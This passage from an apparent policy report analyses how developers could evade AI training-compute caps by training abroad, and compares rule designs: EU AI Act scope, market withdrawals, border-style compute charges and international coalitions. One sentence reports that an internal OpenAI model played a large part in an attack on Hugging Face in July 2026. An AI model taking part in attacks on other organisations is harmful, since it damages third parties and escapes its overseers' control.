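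The researchers would need to know each developer's true training compute, including compute from rented and smuggled chips. They should also test models right after pre-training, before the stage where distillation usually helps most. Otherwise they might confuse the effect of the rule with the effect of new safeguards against distillation, which hit some of the same companies in the same months. They would also have to check that exposed and unexposed developers had been improving at similar rates before the rule.

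Even then, the estimate could be too low. If Moonshot invented a better method because of the rule and published it, Zhipu could adopt it within months, and the difference between them would disappear even though the rule had caused the improvement. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones wouldn't solve this, because American companies read the same papers.

The small number of companies may be the greatest obstacle to a study. Perhaps a dozen Chinese developers train large models, and each releases a major one once or twice a year. Researchers would probably need several years of releases to detect a small or moderate effect, and by then BIS may have changed the rule again.

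## How the design of a rule changes the response

Chinese developers could train models in Malaysia because American rules covered where chips went and who acquired them, but not who rented them. Any limit on training compute will have similar gaps. Where they are depends on what makes the law apply to a training run: the place of training, the developer's nationality, the chips or the sale of the finished model.

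Suppose the United States limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP, and an American developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The developer rents Nvidia chips in Finland, trains the model there and offers it to American customers.

| The rule attaches to | Does training in Finland help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Yes | Nothing else is needed |
| Developer's nationality | No | Moving the company's headquarters and ownership abroad |
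| Chips | No, if the rule covers how foreign data centres use them | Chips from a supplier outside the rule |
| Sale of the model | No | Withholding the model from American customers |

A rule that covers training within a country's borders is the easiest to enforce, because the government can inspect data centres on its own soil, but it is also the easiest to avoid. A rule based on nationality still applies when a developer trains in Finland, but it doesn't restrict foreign rivals, which could still overtake that developer. Investors could also fund a new developer founded abroad.

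A rule on chips applies to every developer that needs them, whatever its nationality. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes one example, the Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026. The Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. But a chip in an authorised data centre in Johor could meet that requirement and still train a model for anyone who rented it. To limit training, a chip rule also has to cover how the chips are used, as the BIS rule of November 2026 does for Chinese customers.

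A rule on sales also covers foreign developers. A government can impose one without power over chips or foreign data centres, but it needs a market that developers don't want to lose.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has such a market, and its AI Act is the main example of a rule on sales, though it sets duties rather than a cap. Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, even free of charge.

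This test doesn't depend on where a model was trained. A developer that moves a training run from Paris to Texas has the same duties when it offers the model in Europe. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act also creates the role of authorised representative, someone in the EU whom regulators can contact about a foreign provider's models. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so training a model in Europe doesn't in itself bring it under the Act.

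Moving abroad doesn't reduce the penalties either. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, however little it sells in Europe.

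The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests. The requests show that the Commission is applying the Act to developers that train elsewhere, though receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

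A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model off the EU market, though perhaps not completely. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies use only internally. This question became more urgent after an internal OpenAI model played a large part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The question also matters for a compute limit, because a developer could use a model it never sells to help build one it does.

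### Models that companies withheld from Europe

Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

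GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually data-protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of compute or poor support for European languages. GovAI relied on public sources, which probably include many of the companies' own explanations, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators.

In June 2024, Ireland's data-protection regulator asked Meta to delay training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta then postponed its AI assistant in Europe, saying that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience", according to TRT World's *Ireland forces Meta to halt AI model launch in Europe*. Training in another country would not have solved the problem, because the regulator was concerned about whose data Meta used.

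A month later, Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models, which could handle text, images and sound, from the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Space War reports that Meta named compliance with the EU's data-protection rules as the issue. Meta still planned to release the models in the UK, which had kept those rules, as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out.

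Other products followed the same pattern. OpenAI's video tool Sora was unavailable in the EU and the UK when it launched in late 2024, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI summaries of search results became available in Europe nine months after the United States, and at first in only eight EU countries.

In June 2026 Apple said it couldn't launch its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that it said would force it to give rival assistants access to users' private data without enough protection, according to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*. A European Commission spokesman said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle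 on your iPhone is Apple's fault*.

These cases show that companies facing a rule on sales may give up a market, at least for a while. But 89% of the releases GovAI studied reached the EU without delay. The EU lacked the highest-ranked model only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software developers could already use the model in their own programs. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. None of the companies seems to have withheld a model because of the amount of compute used to train it.

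### Turning a sales rule into a cap

A cap that applies to sales could fail to reduce training even if every company obeyed it. Suppose the EU banned the sale of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could train one model with 10^26 FLOP for the rest of the world and another with 10^25 FLOP for Europe. At $2 an hour for an H100, the European model would cost about $14 million to train. Europeans would get worse models, and the amount of training worldwide would hardly change.

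To affect training elsewhere, the EU would have to close its market to any company that had exceeded the limit anywhere. The company would then compare what it would lose in Europe with what the larger model would earn elsewhere. If Europe provides a share m of its profit, and the larger model would raise profit elsewhere by a fraction g, leaving pays when

(1 − m)(1 + g) > 1, or g > m/(1 − m)

| Share of profit from the regulated market | Gain elsewhere that makes leaving worthwhile |
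|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 100% |

The middle row is based on Apple, which made nearly 27% of its sales last year in Europe, according to PhoneArena, though Apple's definition of Europe extends well beyond the EU. A developer that expected a more capable model to double its profit would leave in the first two cases. The calculation covers only one year's profit, and a company racing for a lasting lead might accept a large loss at first. Several large markets would probably have to impose a sales condition together for it to cap training worldwide.

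### The parallel with carbon border charges

Climate policy offers a milder approach. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. In simplified form:

charge = emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad)

A steelmaker therefore saves nothing on its European sales by moving to a country without a carbon price. A country that priced compute with permits could do the same for AI models:

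charge = training compute × (home permit price − permit price paid abroad)

If permits at home cost $1 per H100-hour, a developer that trained a model abroad with 10^26 FLOP would owe about $70 million, the same as if it had trained the model at home.

One difficulty is that a steelmaker emits more carbon for each extra tonne it sells, whereas a developer trains a model once for all its customers. If the country had 5% of a model's customers, it could charge for all of the training or for 5% of it. Charging the full $70 million might lead the developer to withhold the model. Charging $3.5 million would keep the model on the market but let the developer keep most of what it saved by training abroad.

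The regulator would also have to know how much compute the developer used. Inspectors can estimate a steelworks' emissions from its fuel and its type of furnace, but they can't tell from a model's file how long training took. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training compute depends on the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but they can't count the tokens. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens could halve its charge by reporting 15 trillion, and the file would be the same size either way. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't check either number.

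*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists training compute as something regulators can verify after training. That is plausible if they can inspect the developer's records and the data centre's logs, but both may be abroad. In a November 2026 open letter, civil-society groups, some members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about compute use, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

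Default values could reduce this problem. EU importers that can't document their emissions may have to pay based on a default value, and a compute regulator could assume that a model took as much compute as others of similar ability. A developer with more efficient methods could pay less by showing the regulator its records. But the default might be far too low for a model distilled from a stronger one, unless it included the compute used to train the stronger model.

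Open weights are harder to regulate because people can copy them without buying anything. Someone in Berlin can download a model from a server in another country, and unlike with steel, there is no customs check and no importer to pay. The AI Act still covers the original provider if it offers the model in the EU. According to Arab48, an open licence can exempt a provider from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. If the provider excludes Europe in its licence, as Meta did, law-abiding companies will avoid the model, but copies will still circulate.

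Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, many of them with open weights. Their draft agreement would instead ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on such models. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s would take about six months to do that much training, so the limit would still permit modest changes to a downloaded model.

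### How many states a limit would need

If the countries with the main markets, chipmakers and data centres shared a limit, a developer would gain little by moving between them. How many countries need to join depends on whether the coalition wants to control new chips or existing ones.

A few governments could be enough to enforce a rule on new chips. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan control most of the supply chain outside China. China would also have to join or face the existing export controls, because it makes some chips of its own and has the strongest rival developers.

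Each additional large member would reduce leakage through chip prices, even without export restrictions. In the earlier model, with a supply elasticity of 0.5, a cap on all American demand has a leakage rate of 33%. The rate falls to 23% if China joins and 17% if the EU does too. If the chipmaking states also refused to sell more chips to non-members, this leakage would stop.

An agreement to cap training compute would need more member countries because of the chips that already exist. On the estimates given earlier, countries other than the United States and China hold the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100,000 of them for about a month, and only a few countries have that many in one place. A run of 10^24 needs only 1,000, so a stricter cap would require far more governments to inspect their data centres. Better training methods would make enforcement harder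 still, since at a threefold improvement each year, a model that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 37 after three years.

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, as the first members of an executive council, and aim for every country to join. They expect that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Their draft would limit relocation in several ways:

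- Within 120 days, members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s to declared sites.
- They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within a country, and wait for approval.
- They would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing.

A developer would therefore face the same limits in any member state and have trouble getting chips anywhere else. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Other countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions.

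Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes starting with an agreement among the United States, China and every other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing. A new international agency would receive reports of computing use directly from the hardware and could lower the limits as algorithms improved. Signatories would restrict exports of high-end hardware to other countries. Starting with this group would include Taiwan and South Korea in the negotiations from the beginning, but more governments would have to agree before the limits took effect.

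Chatham House argues that governments should combine several layers of control: compute thresholds, restrictions on the use of finished models, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Getting around all three would be harder than getting around one. But if countries act alone, each layer will have gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen. A customer that failed an American cloud provider's identity check could rent from a provider in a country that required none. The rental of chips in Johor supports this argument, though Chatham House doesn't estimate how many countries would have to take part.

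No such coalition is close to forming. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American elections in November 2026 and is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. So far, those efforts seem to concern safety testing and incidents rather than a limit on compute.

### Retaliation and substitute suppliers

A government that regulates what companies do abroad gives other governments a reason to retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A European ban on selling large models would mainly affect American developers, and the United States could respond by withholding chips that Europe can't make.

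A coalition that uses its control of chips too freely could also drive customers to the suppliers it wants to exclude. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that in 2026 the US government blocked or delayed foreign access to the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, called technology that Europeans could use only with permission "a dependency" and proposed that Anthropic move its headquarters to the EU. The investor Xiaoyin Qu suggested that European companies could run Chinese models on their own chips. Chatham House also links the growth of national AI projects to unpredictable American policy.

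One reply is that the substitutes are still poor, since Huawei can barely supply its Chinese customers. The Decoder considers Anthropic's move unrealistic and thinks adopting Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. It adds that American developers rely on European revenue to pay for training, which gives Europe some bargaining power and both sides a reason to avoid a complete break. A rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign companies gives other governments less reason to retaliate than a sudden ban on foreign users. The AI Act, for example, covers France's Mistral as well as OpenAI.

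This reply is fairly strong for a limit that lasts a year or two, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, long enough for other countries to build their own chip industries. Their coalition would need members that wanted to stay. Giving American and Chinese inspectors a veto over everyone's larger training runs would make other countries less willing to stay, because they would again depend on foreign permission.
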